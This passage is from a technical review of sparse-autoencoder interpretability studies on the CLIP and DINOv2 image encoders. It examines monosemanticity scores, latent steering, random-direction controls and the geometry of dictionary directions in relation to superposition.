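| Pach and colleagues | CLIP (large), three others | Mostly class | Four layers of CLIP and the final output | 1 to 64 latents per dimension |
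| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 (base) | Patch | Layer 11 of 12 | 24,576 latents, 768 dimensions |
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP (base) | Class and patch | Every layer | 49,152 latents, 768 dimensions |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2 and CLIP | Class | Final layer, and all 40 layers of DINOv2 | 8 to 32 latents per dimension |

The choice of layer matters most for the class token. This token starts out the same for every image and has to collect information from the patches, so a dictionary fitted to it at an early layer has little to describe. Olson and colleagues found hardly any active latents for it in the early layers of DINOv2. In CLIP, Joseph and colleagues saw the number of latents active on the class token rise around layers 6 and 7 of 12. Patch tokens activate hundreds of latents at every depth, far more than the tokens of a language model do.

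Researchers can also study the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each block that processes each token separately. DUNE splits the channels that the MLP writes to the residual stream. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, receives an MLP's input and predicts its output. Its latents replace the MLP's computation, whereas those of an ordinary autoencoder describe the result. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. Researchers can then trace connections between latents through weights, much as Olah and colleagues traced the car detector in InceptionV1. But a transcoder may compute the output differently from the MLP, so researchers also need to test its circuits by intervention.

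### From browsing latents to scoring them

Hugo Fry's *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* (2024) was one of the earliest attempts to find interpretable latents in CLIP's image encoder. Joseph and colleagues list several others from the same year. Gytis Daujotas used CLIP latents to modify the output of an image generator, and Rao and colleagues used CLIP's own vectors to name latents automatically. Lim and colleagues introduced PatchSAE, which shows where in an image a latent is active.

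This early work was mostly about whether a dictionary could find readable latents at all. Comparing dictionaries required a score for each latent, and Pach and colleagues proposed one in 2025. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

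Here $\tilde a_n$ is the activation of latent $k$ on image $n$, rescaled so that its minimum over the collection is 0 and its maximum is 1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$ from a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2.

Suppose the collection contains two parrots, a phone and a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

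| | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Phone | Ruler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot latent | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Mixed channel | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the parrot latent, only the parrot pair has any weight. For the mixed channel, the parrot pair has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the two pairs that include the phone have a combined weight of 1. The channel's score is therefore (0.24 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 1.24, or about 0.25.

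Pach and colleagues used autoencoders that keep an average of 20 latents active per activation vector. Their preferred version, the Matryoshka autoencoder, arranges its latents in nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the vector using only its own latents. This pushes general properties into the small first group and leaves the details to the remaining latents. The table gives results for CLIP's 768-dimensional final output. The averages and reconstruction figures come from the paper's preprint.

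| Expansion factor | Number of units | Best score | Average score | Variance rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 76.0 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2 |

The best score rises with dictionary size, partly because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. A perfect 1.00 may also mean very little. If a latent is active on just two images, its score is their similarity, so two near-identical photographs are enough to produce a perfect score. The average score is more informative and peaks at an expansion factor of 4.

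Even when the dictionary had only as many latents as the layer had channels, about 90 per cent of the latents scored higher than the original channels. This improvement cannot show superposition, because such a dictionary has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, and the result is equally consistent with a rotated representation. The three other image encoders, SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL, gave a similar result, with best scores between 0.59 and 0.83 for dictionaries as wide as the layer.

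The wider dictionaries are more directly relevant to superposition because the number of latents above any given score keeps growing with width, even as the average score falls. If these latents represented distinct features, they would soon outnumber the 768 dimensions.

Pach and colleagues tested how distinct the latents are by comparing the 16 top images of every pair of latents in the dictionary with an expansion factor of 16. Only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs had any image in common, and only 20 pairs shared most of their images, so exact duplicates are evidently rare. However, about 15,000 pairs would overlap even if each latent's 16 images were drawn at random from ImageNet's training set. The test also does not detect when the dictionary has split one feature into several latents. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs of koalas, so 80 koala latents could each have 16 different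 top images.

### What the monosemanticity score measures

The original channels all have nearly identical scores, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0002 at the final output. All 768 channels are unlikely to be equally polysemantic, and the formula may explain the similarity more simply.

A residual-stream channel is rarely at its minimum. After rescaling, its value on a typical photograph might be about 0.5, so nearly every pair of images counts toward its score. Suppose a collection has 50,000 photographs, and a channel has a value of 1 on 50 koala photographs and 0.5 on the rest. The koalas form 1,225 pairs with a weight of 1. About 2.5 million pairs of a koala and another photograph have a weight of 0.5, and about 1.25 billion pairs without a koala have a weight of 0.25. Koala pairs then make up about four millionths of the total weight. The channel's score would be close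 to the average similarity of two random photographs, even though its top images all show koalas.

A latent is zero on most images, so the formula excludes nearly all of these pairs. Much of the gap between channels and latents may therefore reflect how often they are active rather than how many things they respond to. A fairer comparison would set each channel to zero except on the images that activate it most, so that it was active as often as a latent. With 20 of 768 latents active per image, this would mean keeping about the top 2.6 per cent of each channel's values.

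Random directions would need the same treatment. Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images along random directions can look as coherent as those for channels, so random directions might score well above 0.0135. Because Pach and colleagues compared latents only with the original channels, their results do not show how much of the score depends on having found the right directions.

The effect of sparsity on the score supports the same conclusion. The table shows the scores Pach and colleagues got with different numbers of active latents, apparently in a dictionary as wide as the layer.

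| Active latents per image | Average score | Variance rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9 |

With only one latent active per image, the dictionary practically sorts the images into clusters. It has the highest average score but leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained. Pach and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and chose 20 active latents as a compromise. Klindt and colleagues had already found that cluster directions can score higher than channels even in untrained networks.

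The score also penalises general features. When Pach and colleagues fitted a Matryoshka autoencoder to photographs of plants and animals, the latents in the first group averaged 0.06 and those in the last 0.24. A latent that responded to all plants and nothing else would be monosemantic in the ordinary sense, but it would score low because trees and mosses look so different.

The scores also depend heavily on the image encoder used to compute them. With DINOv2, the average score of the latents at an expansion factor of 4 was about 17 times that of the original channels. With a smaller CLIP model, the same latents averaged 0.62 and the same channels 0.48, a ratio of only 1.3. Scores from different encoders therefore cannot be compared directly, and no fixed threshold separates monosemantic latents from the rest. Both encoders may also miss what matters to the network, as CLIP did with the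 ResNet-50 channel for triangles.

The ranking of latents seems more reliable than the size of the score. In a user study with 71 participants, Pach and colleagues showed the top 16 images of two units side by side and asked which set's images were more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people answered each of the 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 per cent, close to chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. Agreement was similar when CLIP replaced DINOv2.

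The participants saw only top images, while the score covers the whole collection. The units came from three dictionaries and from CLIP's original channels, but the study breaks down agreement only by the size of the score difference. The study therefore supports using the score to rank units by their top images, but it does not establish whether the formula is biased for or against the original channels.

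### What CLIP and DINOv2 latents respond to

Stevens and colleagues looked for latents by starting from examples instead of scores. In their tool, a user selects patches in an image, and the program sums each latent's activations over those patches, picks the latents with the highest totals, and shows other images that activate each one. They used the tool to compare CLIP with DINOv2, which has the same general architecture but was trained without captions.

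One CLIP latent responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest match in the DINOv2 dictionary also responded to the Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Another CLIP latent responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the same images activated various latents for visual details such as crumpled metal.

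Stevens and colleagues conclude that learning from captions gives CLIP concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is consistent with Goh and colleagues' finding that CLIP has channels for famous people. But the absence of a "Brazil" latent doesn't show that DINOv2 has no such feature. Dictionaries can miss directions that a network is known to use, and dictionaries fitted from different random starts can differ. The TopK dictionaries for ConvNeXt, for example, missed the classifier's weight vectors. A linear probe for Brazilian images on DINOv2's activation vectors would better test whether the information is there.

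These examples add to the evidence for interpretable latents, including some that span very different images. They do not show how common such latents are, because the researchers found them by hand. The researchers also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by inspecting the latents, which favours dictionaries that look interpretable. The study did not compare the latents with random directions, so it is unclear how often a similar search through 24,576 random directions would find a plausible match.

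### Editing patches in CLIP and DINOv2

The same study tested some latents by intervention. Stevens and colleagues encode a patch token $h$, change the activation of one latent from $z_k$ to $z'_k$, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels out, which leaves

$$h' = h + (z'_k - z_k)\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the latent's dictionary direction. The edit therefore moves the token along that direction only, and the parts that the dictionary failed to rebuild remain as they were.

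Researchers trained a linear classifier for CLIP to recognise 200 bird species. When they suppressed a latent for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and removing a pattern like the black necklace of a Canada warbler changed it to Wilson's warbler. These are good causal tests because the latent's label predicts which kind of species should replace the original.

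For DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear map to label each patch with one of 151 categories. Suppressing a sand latent over the whole image changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. Suppressing a car latent also removed a van from the predictions. They take the small effect on other patches as evidence that the latents are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions hardly overlap.

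That conclusion doesn't follow if suppression means setting the latent to zero. Where the sand latent is already zero, $z'_k - z_k$ is zero, so the edit leaves the token unchanged whatever the angle between the directions. The result mainly shows that the latent is active in the right places. To test for overlap, one would add sand to a patch that already contains, say, a wall and check whether the reading for the wall changes. Evidence for superposition requires this interference check.

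The edits show that some latents have specific effects on the output. But they involve only a few latents in layers with 768 dimensions, and the study gives no success rate over a random sample.

### Steering a language model through CLIP

Pach and colleagues ran a larger test with LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about an image by converting CLIP's patch tokens into inputs for a language model. They fitted a dictionary with an expansion factor of 64 to tokens from CLIP's layer 22, set one latent to a chosen value in every token and passed the decoded tokens on, leaving the language model unchanged. Unlike Stevens and colleagues, they describe no step that adds back the reconstruction error, so their edits may remove other information too.

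In one example, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. Raising the activation of a pencil latent first gave the poem some attributes of a pencil and eventually turned it into a poem about pencils. Setting a knife latent to a negative value made LLaVA first describe the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then leave them out, while still mentioning the strawberries beside them.

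To measure this, they compared each of 100 latents with a difference-in-means direction, found by subtracting one image set's average activation vector from another's. A language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage that met each criterion.

| Test | Criterion | SAE latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept | Concept appears | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| | Answer follows the prompt | 85.8 | 66.2 |
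| | Both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Removing a concept | Concept disappears | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| | Unrelated content remains | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| | Both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

The latents added and removed concepts about as effectively as the simpler directions but did less damage to the rest of the answer, which suggests that a latent's direction carries less unrelated content. Still, more than half of the attempts to add a concept failed at least one criterion. Pach and colleagues report that a latent for golden retrievers can make the model mention any dog, and that some latents with clear top images have no clear effect.

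They also steered 1,000 latents one at a time with the blank image and prompted LLaVA for a one-word description. The average CLIP similarity between each word and the latent's top images rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. Mismatched pairs of images and category names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs averaged 0.283, so the gain from steering was about half the gap between them.

This experiment comes close to what evidence for superposition requires, since it tested 1,000 latents in layer 22 of this CLIP model, which has 1,024 dimensions. But an average over the latents doesn't show how many of them worked or how many different concepts they added. It would also have helped to steer along 1,000 random directions for comparison and check whether each resulting word matched that direction's own top images.

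### Counting steerable latents

Joseph and colleagues counted the latents that can steer the model's output. They used CLIP without a language model and compared its image vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words to get a probability for each word. Then they raised one latent to a very high activation and measured how the probabilities changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes over all words, averaged over images. If a latent moves all the probability evenly onto $c$ words that were unlikely before, its score is about $1/c$.

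A latent counted as steerable if its score exceeded 0.1, which roughly means that it shifts the output to ten words or fewer. Of 12,000 latents sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11 per cent) met this criterion. About 100 of them moved practically all the probability to a single word. One latent made CLIP choose "dragon" for any image, while another spread the probability over words related to helicopters.

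The sample contains more steerable latents than the layer's 768 dimensions. Many of these latents must lead to the same words, however, because the sampled latents together reached only about 550 of the 5,000 words, fewer than the number of dimensions. The sample covered only a quarter of the dictionary, so the whole dictionary may well reach more than 768 words.

Even successful steering would not prove superposition. If a hundred words are points around a circle in a plane, pushing an activation vector far enough towards any one of them makes that word the nearest. A hundred directions can therefore select a hundred words in only two dimensions, but this does not show that the plane can represent the words in a way that lets a decoder recover them. Strong steering in the last layer of CLIP may work similarly, because little more than a normalisation step and a linear map separates a latent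 from the comparison with words. Joseph and colleagues note, in discussing the latents with diffuse effects, that natural images may never produce such activations.

The comparison with channels is also uneven because it sets 192 channels, a quarter of the total, against about 12,000 latents. About the same share of channels were steerable, and the 192 channels reached about 50 words, which is more per unit than the latents reached. The dictionary's advantage might therefore come from its size. The obvious control would be 12,000 random directions, but the steerability results are compared only with channels.

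Another limitation is that the score does not depend on what the words mean. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent splitting the probability between "carrot" and "organization" would count as highly steerable. The score also does not measure whether the words match the images that activate the latent.

Their practical tests partly check this. When CLIP classifies photographs of celebrities by gender, its answers partly depend on hair colour. Joseph and colleagues identified latents that were more active for blond people and set them to zero. At the best layers, this raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent, while suppressing channels chosen in the same way raised it to 78.9 per cent at most. On images of birds with misleading backgrounds, the improvement was smaller, from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, and there was none at many layers. The tests also included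 random ablations as a control.

Suppressing latents worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to mislead CLIP. On three test sets, accuracy rose from 66 to 72, from 63 to 67 and from 54 to 79 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the 495 suppressed latents have a causal effect as a group, but it doesn't show that each one represents a separate feature.

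### Unfamiliar images and a control with random directions

Olson and colleagues tested whether latents remain useful on images unlike those used to fit the dictionary. They trained one linear classifier on the original class-token vectors and another on the latent activations, using ImageNet photographs for both. They measured both classifiers' accuracy on new photographs, pencil sketches, natural images selected to be difficult, and artistic renditions.

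| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult images | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 vectors | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 latents | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP vectors | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP latents | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |

The results are mixed, though Olson and colleagues describe them as an improvement. DINOv2's latents did better on three of the four unfamiliar sets but lost almost nine points on artistic renditions. CLIP's latents did better on two and worse on two. A ResNet's latents did worse on every set. A dictionary fitted to ordinary photographs may lack directions for things that appear only in paintings and cartoons.

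The latents contain no information that was absent from the original vectors, so the gains must come from the encoder's nonlinear step making some of that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Superposition would predict this, since a decoder with a ReLU can recover overlapping features that a linear one cannot. But many nonlinear expansions make classification easier, whether or not features overlap. When Olson and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty, accuracy returned to about the level of the original vectors, so the larger number of inputs was not enough by itself to produce the gains.

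Their other experiment tested whether latents correspond to general categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet categories that activate it and found the narrowest WordNet category that includes them all. Coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet members that activate the latent. A latent that activates for all sharks and rays, and nothing else, has a coverage of 1. If it also activated for warships, the narrowest common category would be so broad that coverage would fall to nearly zero.

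| Directions, all 40 layers of DINOv2 | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

Unlike the others, this comparison includes an equal number of random directions, and the latents clearly outperform them. Having many directions to search through therefore does not fully explain why some latents match whole categories. The control would be even stronger if the random directions were also active on as few images as the latents, since a direction that responds to hundreds of unrelated categories can hardly reach high coverage.

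These counts are too small to show that the model has more features than dimensions. The 479 latents are spread across 40 layers, about 12 per layer, and each layer has 1,536 dimensions. In layer 36, 90 latents that respond to several categories reached full coverage, including ones for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. ImageNet's hierarchy may contain too few categories to reveal thousands of distinct features, much as Broden contained too few labels.

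Principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which activation vectors vary most, would be another useful baseline, but none of the four studies uses them in its main comparisons. A layer has at most as many principal directions as dimensions, so they could match the size of only a dictionary with an expansion factor of 1, such as Pach and colleagues' smallest. Scoring the same layer's principal directions, with each one active on as few images as a latent, would show how much of the improvement requires a sparse dictionary.

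## The geometry of directions found in DINOv2

If a layer represents far more features than it has dimensions, and a decoder can still recover them, we would expect their directions to overlap as little as possible. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Into the Rabbit Hull* by fitting 32,000 directions to DINOv2's tokens. The directions overlapped more than random ones would. This result and several other measurements led them to propose a different account of how the model arranges its features.

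### The least possible overlap

Fel, Wang and colleagues start from a simple picture of superposition in which a layer has many more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at once. The condition on angles is stricter than the definition used so far, which requires only that a decoder can recover the features.

The coherence of a set of directions is the degree to which they overlap. Its strictest measure is the largest absolute inner product between any two directions of length 1:

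$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

$\mu$ is 0 if all the directions are at right angles and close to 1 if any two nearly coincide. A Grassmannian frame is the arrangement that makes $\mu$ as small as possible for a given number of directions. The three directions at 120 degrees in the first section's example form a Grassmannian frame with a $\mu$ of 0.5.

Nobody has a formula for the best arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, so Fel, Wang and colleagues approximated the arrangement numerically. After six hours on a graphics processor, their arrangement had a $\mu$ of 0.066, and the theoretical lower bound is 0.036. Random directions would have a $\mu$ of about 0.21, because a few of their 512 million pairs lie unusually close together.

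A typical pair of random directions overlaps by about 0.036 (as a root mean square), and no arrangement of 32,000 directions can do noticeably better. The advantage of a Grassmannian frame is that it avoids the unusually close pairs. A standard theorem on sparse recovery shows why this matters. A decoder can always identify the $k$ active directions from their weighted sum if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

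The theorem guarantees recovery with up to eight active directions for the computed frame and up to two for random frames. These limits are for the worst case, so most combinations remain recoverable well beyond them.

### Eight latents out of 32,000

The study uses DINOv2-B, the 768-dimensional version of the model. Each image gives 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, one class token and four registers. The autoencoder has an expansion factor of about 42, keeps an average of eight latents active per token and accounts for more than 88 per cent of the variance. The researchers chose its size and sparsity in advance, so the finding is only that eight directions per token are enough for this level of accuracy.

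The dictionary is archetypal, so its directions are weighted averages of real activation vectors. These averages fill the vectors' convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the vectors and the straight line between any two of its points. To make the computation feasible, Fel, Wang and colleagues averaged 128,000 cluster centres instead of the hundreds of millions of original vectors. They chose this type of dictionary because it changes less from one fit to the next.

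They then averaged each latent's activation at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. Most latents are active at many positions, but several hundred are active only on registers. Judging from examples, these appear to respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and wide-angle lens distortion. This fits the idea that registers hold information about the scene rather than about one patch.

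Only one latent is active exclusively on the class token. It is active for every image and probably marks the token's position. The class token may still contain much more information, since it can share latents with other tokens. The dictionary may also fit the class token poorly. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that the class token had the highest reconstruction error in an earlier archetypal dictionary for the same model.

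Registers make up 4 of the 261 tokens, and the same share of 32,000 latents would be about 490, so the number of register latents is less surprising than it looks. These latents also make angles harder to use as evidence for superposition. A latent active only on registers is never active on the same token as one active only on patches, so the two could share a direction without interfering, provided the decoder had access to the token type.

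Other latents are active everywhere except on a particular object. In pictures of rabbits, for example, one latent is active on the grass and the background but not on the rabbit. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They masked random parts of each image thousands of times and found that the activation depends mainly on the object itself. This confirms the earlier concern about heat maps over patch tokens.

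### Crowded directions

Most pairs of directions in the dictionary are nearly at right angles, but strongly overlapping pairs are more common than among random directions. Some directions form tight clusters. The dictionary is therefore further from a Grassmannian frame than a random set would be.

The directions are also concentrated in part of the 768-dimensional space. Singular values measure how much of the dictionary lies along each of 768 perpendicular axes. If 32,000 directions of length 1 were spread evenly, every singular value would be about 6.5. The measured values instead start high and fall steeply.

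These two findings are closely related. For directions $d_i$ with singular values $\sigma_k$,

$$\sum_{i,j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^4$$

The sum of the squared singular values is fixed at 32,000, so an uneven spectrum increases the average squared overlap. If the directions were spread evenly over only 300 of the dimensions, for example, their typical overlap would be 0.058 instead of 0.036. The spectrum alone does not show the tight clusters.

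Two features whose directions overlap by 0.97 would be hard to tell apart if both could be active at once, because a linear decoder that separated them would multiply the variance of any noise in its readings by about 17. But the directions in a cluster may not represent separate features. In the earlier example of a layer that represents the orientation of a curve with four numbers, detectors for curves 10 degrees apart have directions that overlap by 0.96, and all of them describe one continuous property. The clusters are therefore better evidence that 32,000 overstates the number of features than that DINOv2 works despite severe interference.

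Each direction is spread over many channels. On Hoyer's index, the directions score slightly above the random level of about 0.20 and far below 1, the score of a direction that uses a single channel. This is consistent with both superposition and a rotated representation.

### Opposite directions and position

A few directions come in almost exactly opposite pairs. In one pair, one direction responds to white shirts and the other to black shirts. In another, one responds to vertical lines and the other to horizontal lines. A Grassmannian frame has no such pairs, because an inner product of −1 raises $\mu$ as much as an inner product of 1.

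Opposite pairs are still compatible with superposition. In Shi and colleagues' smallest case, two rare features point in opposite directions along one channel, and a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly. A Grassmannian frame is the best arrangement when positive and negative interference do equal harm, but they don't with a ReLU, which removes negative interference.

This can also be explained without superposition. Latent activations cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs two latents to describe a single property that ranges from dark to light. White shirts and black shirts may be the two ends of one feature, which is how Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret them. In either case, the layer stores one number along one line, and we cannot tell from the angle between the latents whether they represent one feature or two.

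Three latents are clear exceptions to the assumption that only a few are active at once. They are weakly active across the entire dataset and indicate whether a token lies towards the left, right or bottom of the image. The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify a token's position at each layer. The classifiers were almost perfect in the early layers and remained accurate up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the space of directions that carry position had shrunk from many dimensions to roughly two. This suggests that the model keeps a token's approximate horizontal and vertical coordinates but discards its exact position.

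A dictionary can need three latents to represent a plane even without superposition. If weights cannot be negative, it takes at least three directions to reach every point in a plane. The dictionary may therefore have more than two latents for position, even though DINOv2 needs only two dimensions to represent it.

When features were active most of the time, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues represented the most important ones at right angles to each other. If DINOv2 does the same, the directions of its other latents should lie mostly outside the position plane, because any overlap would cause interference on every token. One could check this by measuring how much of each direction lies in the plane.

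### Latents that occur together

Because only active features interfere, superposition works best when features that often occur together have directions at right angles. For each pair of latents, Fel, Wang and colleagues compared the inner product of the directions with how strongly the two latents are active together. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.28, so the inner product accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in joint activity. One would not expect a positive correlation from this simple picture of superposition.

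Fel, Wang and colleagues note that a positive correlation might be built into any linear reconstruction, which could explain part of the correlation observed here. If $Z$ contains the latent activations and $D$ the directions, multiplying each pair's joint activity by its inner product and adding up the results gives $\lVert ZD \rVert^2$, the total squared length of the reconstructed vectors, which is always positive. This argument doesn't determine the size of the correlation, because the sum also includes each latent paired with itself.

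The latents do not separate clearly into groups based on which ones are active together, but groups do appear when the researchers select latents by task. They took linear classifiers for recognising ImageNet categories, outlining objects and estimating depth, and ranked the latents by how much each contributes to the classifier's result. The top 50 latents for outlining all follow the edges of objects. The top latents for depth include some that respond to converging lines, some to shadows and some to changes in fine detail.

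Within each task, the directions of the top 100 latents overlap more than randomly selected directions from the dictionary and occupy fewer dimensions. Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that DINOv2 arranges its directions by function. But the way the latents were selected explains some of the overlap. If two directions each have an inner product of 0.5 with the same classifier weight vector, their components along that vector contribute 0.25 to the inner product between them. A fairer baseline would select the most useful of 32,000 random directions for the task in the same way, then measure how much they overlap.

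### How much the dictionary method contributes

The directions in an archetypal dictionary might be crowded because they are constrained to be averages of real activation vectors. Such averages keep whatever the vectors have in common and tend to lie along the axes where the vectors vary most. Fel, Wang and colleagues compare their dictionary's geometry with random directions and with a Grassmannian frame, but neither comparison shows how an unconstrained sparse autoencoder would arrange its directions.

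Fel, Lubana and colleagues provide the closest available control. They fitted several dictionaries of 2,000 latents to DINOv2. The table also includes calculated values for random directions. The stable rank is the total squared length of all the directions divided by the part that lies along the most crowded axis. The effective rank uses all the singular values, so it depends less on that one axis. Both would be 768 if the directions were spread perfectly evenly.

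| Dictionary | Variance rebuilt (%) | Largest overlap | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9 | 0.84 | 86.8 | 363 |
| TopK | 89.5 | 0.73 | 141.6 | 372 |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 89.9 | 0.56 | 128.0 | 371 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3 | 0.97 | 5.9 | 310 |
| Random directions (calculated) | – | 0.18 | about 290 | about 720 |

The constraint concentrates the directions much more along a single axis. In the relaxed archetypal dictionary, one axis accounts for about 17 per cent of the directions' total squared length. In the TopK dictionary, which reconstructs the activations equally well, no axis accounts for more than 0.7 per cent. If all the directions have length 1, the archetypal dictionary's stable rank of 5.9 means that its typical overlap is at least 0.17, nearly five times the random level.

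The archetypal dictionary also scores far lower than TopK (0.012 versus 135.7) on a measure of how often latents with opposing directions are active together. The constraint could therefore also have contributed to the positive correlation between overlap and joint activity.

The constraint does not explain all the crowding, because the unconstrained dictionaries are also less evenly spread than random directions. Their largest overlaps are high too, but this is a weak basis for comparison because one near-duplicate pair among two million is enough to raise the figure. These numbers also do not transfer directly to the dictionary of 32,000, because the smaller archetypal dictionary allowed slight departures from the convex hull and about 10 per cent of its latents could be active at once, compared with eight of the 32,000 in the larger one.

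The activations vary more along some axes than others. Because the reconstruction error is squared, adding directions to the dictionary reduces it most where the variation is greatest. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the steep spectrum, and speculate that DINOv2's last normalisation step may stretch the space further. Uneven variance is not by itself evidence against superposition, since it would also arise if some features were stronger or more common than others.

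To separate these causes, one could fit the same archetypal dictionary to artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as DINOv2's tokens but no other structure. Any crowding in that dictionary would have to come from the variance and the method. Fitting an unconstrained dictionary of 32,000 latents to the real tokens would show the effect of the convex hull constraint.

### Sums of mixtures

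Fel, Wang and colleagues believe that the geometry reflects something about DINOv2 itself. They also looked at the tokens of single images without a dictionary. The tokens of one image vary mainly along a few axes, and their values change smoothly across an object, even after the researchers removed the directions that carry position. Variation along a few axes is consistent with superposition, because an image with only a few active features would produce it. But the smooth changes suggested that each token might be a mixture of a few reference points.

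Attention heads in a transformer produce mixtures. Each block has several heads, which move information between tokens. A head turns every token into a value vector, assigns the vectors positive weights that sum to 1, and returns their weighted average, which always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. The block then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. The total therefore lies in the Minkowski sum of the mapped convex hulls, which is the set of all sums formed by taking one point from each hull.

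In an invented example with two heads and two channels, head 1 mixes two kinds of animal and head 2 mixes two colours. The value vectors already include the linear map.

| Head | Value vectors | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rabbit (4, 1), fox (0, 1) | 0.75, 0.25 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | Brown (1, 0), white (1, 4) | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 2) |
| Sum | | | (4, 3) |

The sums for all possible weights fill a square with corners at (1, 1), (5, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 5). Each corner combines one pure animal with one pure colour.

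The Minkowski representation hypothesis applies this idea to the whole activation space. It assumes a large set of fixed reference points, called archetypes, divided into groups. An activation vector draws on a small set $S$ of those groups and adds one mixture from each:

$$h = \sum_{t \in S} \sum_j z_{t,j}\, a_{t,j}, \qquad z_{t,j} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{t,j} = 1$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is archetype $j$ of group $t$, and $z_{t,j}$ is its weight. A token on a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of colours and a mixture of textures.

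The main difference from the simple picture, in which a feature direction has no natural end, is that a concept has a limit, because the weight of an archetype cannot exceed 1. In the example, raising the first channel from 4 to 5 makes the animal pure rabbit, and raising it further gives a vector that the two heads cannot produce. The hypothesis predicts that steering along a direction should help up to a point and then stop helping or become harmful. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with sparse autoencoders often fails at high strengths.

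The hypothesis still allows more archetypes than dimensions and still describes an activation vector as a weighted sum, so it is best understood as a restriction on the additive model of superposition. Fel, Wang and colleagues call it a refinement and explicitly avoid claiming that their results contradict the simpler model.

They prove that the output of an attention block lies in a Minkowski sum of this kind, but this result falls well short of the hypothesis. The value vectors in a head come from the image's tokens, so they change with every image, whereas the hypothesis requires fixed archetypes. Every head also contributes to every token, while the hypothesis allows only a few groups to be active. The residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier blocks and of MLPs, which are not mixtures of value vectors.

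The further claim that a block can reach every point in the sum depends on each head being able to produce any set of weights. This is unrealistic here because heads in a transformer of this size usually compare tokens using 64 numbers, too few to produce every pattern of weights over 261 tokens.

### Testing the hypothesis

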